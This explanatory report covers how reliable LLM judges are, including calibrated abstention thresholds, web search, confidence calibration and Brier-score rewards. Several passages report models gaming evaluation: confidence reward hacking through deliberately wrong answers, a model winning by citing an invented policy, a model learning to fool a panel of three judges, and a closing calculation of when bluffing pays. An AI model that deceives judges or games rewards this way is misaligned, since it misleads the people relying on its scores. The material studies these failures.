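In one example, a judge accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it well documented. The judge rejected the answer after search results named Johnny Depp instead.

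The researchers choose the thresholds with a set of answers whose correctness they know. For each pair of thresholds, they count the errors among the verdicts that stand and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. They accept the thresholds only if this limit is no higher than a target, such as 20%. With no errors in m verdicts, the formula is simple:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

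It therefore takes 59 flawless verdicts to support a target of 5%, and more if the judge makes any mistakes.

The guarantee assumes that the known answers and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, and that the thresholds were fixed in advance. The main experiments do not meet the second condition, because the researchers searched for the thresholds that let the judge decide the most cases. They also report a correction for this search, which can greatly reduce the number of cases the judge decides. With a target error rate of 20%, the small judge Qwen3-8B decided 82% of cases on one benchmark without the correction and 5% with it. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction much too strict, because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Even without it, average error rates stayed at or below the target, which is good evidence that the method works but not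 a formal guarantee.

The target also limits the judge's overall error rate rather than its false-positive rate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its error rate is 20%, which meets the target, even though it accepted all 20 incorrect answers.

With a strict target, people still have to judge most of the answers. At a target of 5%, Qwen3-8B decided 12% of one model's answers on the easiest benchmark and almost none on the other three.

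Letting the judge search helped, though perhaps less than the researchers conclude. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Qwen3-8B decided 5% of cases from memory and 74% when it could search, again with a target of 20%. Asking it to check its own verdict without new evidence raised the share only to 7%. But when the researchers used the search prompt without any results, the judge decided 57%. Most of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from the search prompt rather than the evidence.

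Abstention works only if a judge is less certain when it is wrong, and judges tend to be overconfident. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a simple linear model to predict from a judge's activations whether its verdict is right. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on checkable tasks was 2.5 points with this method, compared with 13.1 for the judge's stated confidence. The method needs about a tenth as much computation as collecting ten verdicts and counting the votes. On an easier benchmark it was too cautious, with a gap of 6.7 points compared with 4.5 for stated confidence, though excess caution is usually less harmful than overconfidence where a false claim could win.

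### Making confident errors expensive

Searching and abstaining make an unsupported claim less likely to succeed. A developer can also increase the penalty when such a claim fails, by requiring each competitor to state how likely its claim is to be true and scoring that probability.

A scoring rule is proper if a competitor gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score, described earlier, is one example. For a competitor that believes its claim with probability p and states q:

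Expected penalty = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The competitor controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. Suppose it estimates that its claim is 60% likely to be true. Stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Stating 95% raises the penalty to about 0.36, and stating 30% raises it to 0.33.

The Brier score has a loophole if it is the only reward. A model can deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding one point for a correct answer:

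Reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty

With honest confidence, the expected reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p². A better answer therefore always pays more.

If the penalty counts twice as much as correctness, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so it does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer for a reward of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They prove that a Brier reward of this kind is safe only if the penalty has no more weight than correctness, and they found that models exploit unsafe rewards in practice.

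Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the necessary evidence. When rewarded only for correctness, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier penalty reduced that gap to 3 points, with accuracy at 62.1%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the gap was still 21 points with the penalty, compared with 46 without it.

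### Why the score needs the truth

Calculating a Brier penalty requires knowing whether the claim was true. Damani and colleagues used questions with known answers. If a judge's verdict is used instead, a competitor does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept the claim. In the payoff model, the often-fooled judge has a 66% chance of accepting a claim that has a 20% chance of being true, so the competitor should state 66%.

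A contest between forecasts or engineering proposals could be scored after the outcomes are known. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a typed decision model that similarly learns partly from what happened after an action. Checking a random sample of claims is enough if competitors cannot predict which ones it will include, but the penalties must then be larger to outweigh the prize for winning. This method cannot score claims that nobody will ever be able to check.

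### Announcing a penalty is not enough

A confidence target like the one Kalai and colleagues propose works only if models follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested an equivalent rule, which rewards abstaining, on 12 versions of small open models. With a 75% target, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%.

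With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more. Instead, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points. The models responded to the option to abstain but barely to the target, even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. Larger models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did abstain more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that always abstains.

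Training can make a penalty for errors effective, but the model may learn to respond only to the penalty it was trained with. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), models trained with a fixed penalty generally need retraining when that penalty changes.

### What happens when a competitor adapts

Yin and colleagues, Soumik, and Badshah and colleagues all used answers that models had already written, so the models could not change them after seeing how the judge had judged them. The results are therefore most relevant to rankings and single contests in which competitors have not studied the judge.

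A warning covers only the tricks its writer has thought of, and may not stop even those. Rewording the judge's instructions did not stop the Llama model from winning by citing an invented policy. Panels of judges are also vulnerable, since Zhou's model learned to fool three judges at once. Making the judge write its own answer first worked well in Zhou's tests, but the model being judged had trained against the ordinary judge and had no chance to adapt to the new procedure.

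The error guarantee for judges that search the web does not extend to a model in training either. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that changing either the judge or the model that writes the answers requires new calibration, and every training step changes the latter. When they repeated their searches three months later, the error rates stayed below the targets even though many of the web pages had changed. But the answers were the same, so this does not test whether the guarantee holds when a model adapts to the judge.

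Two remedies have had some success against models that adapt. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a critic with a strict word limit kept accuracy near its peak without using true answers in the reward. Damani and colleagues' reward, which did use true answers, kept a model's confidence much closer to its accuracy.

Their model was not competing against anyone, but in a contest the reward for winning can outweigh the Brier penalty. With the often-fooled judge, an agent that assigns its claim a 20% chance of being true wins 66% of the time by asserting it and 50% by hedging. Claiming 95% confidence instead of 20% adds 0.75², or about 0.56, to its expected penalty. Because bluffing raises the chance of winning by 0.16, it is still the better strategy if the reward for winning is more than 0.56 ÷ 0.16, or about 3.5, times the largest possible penalty.
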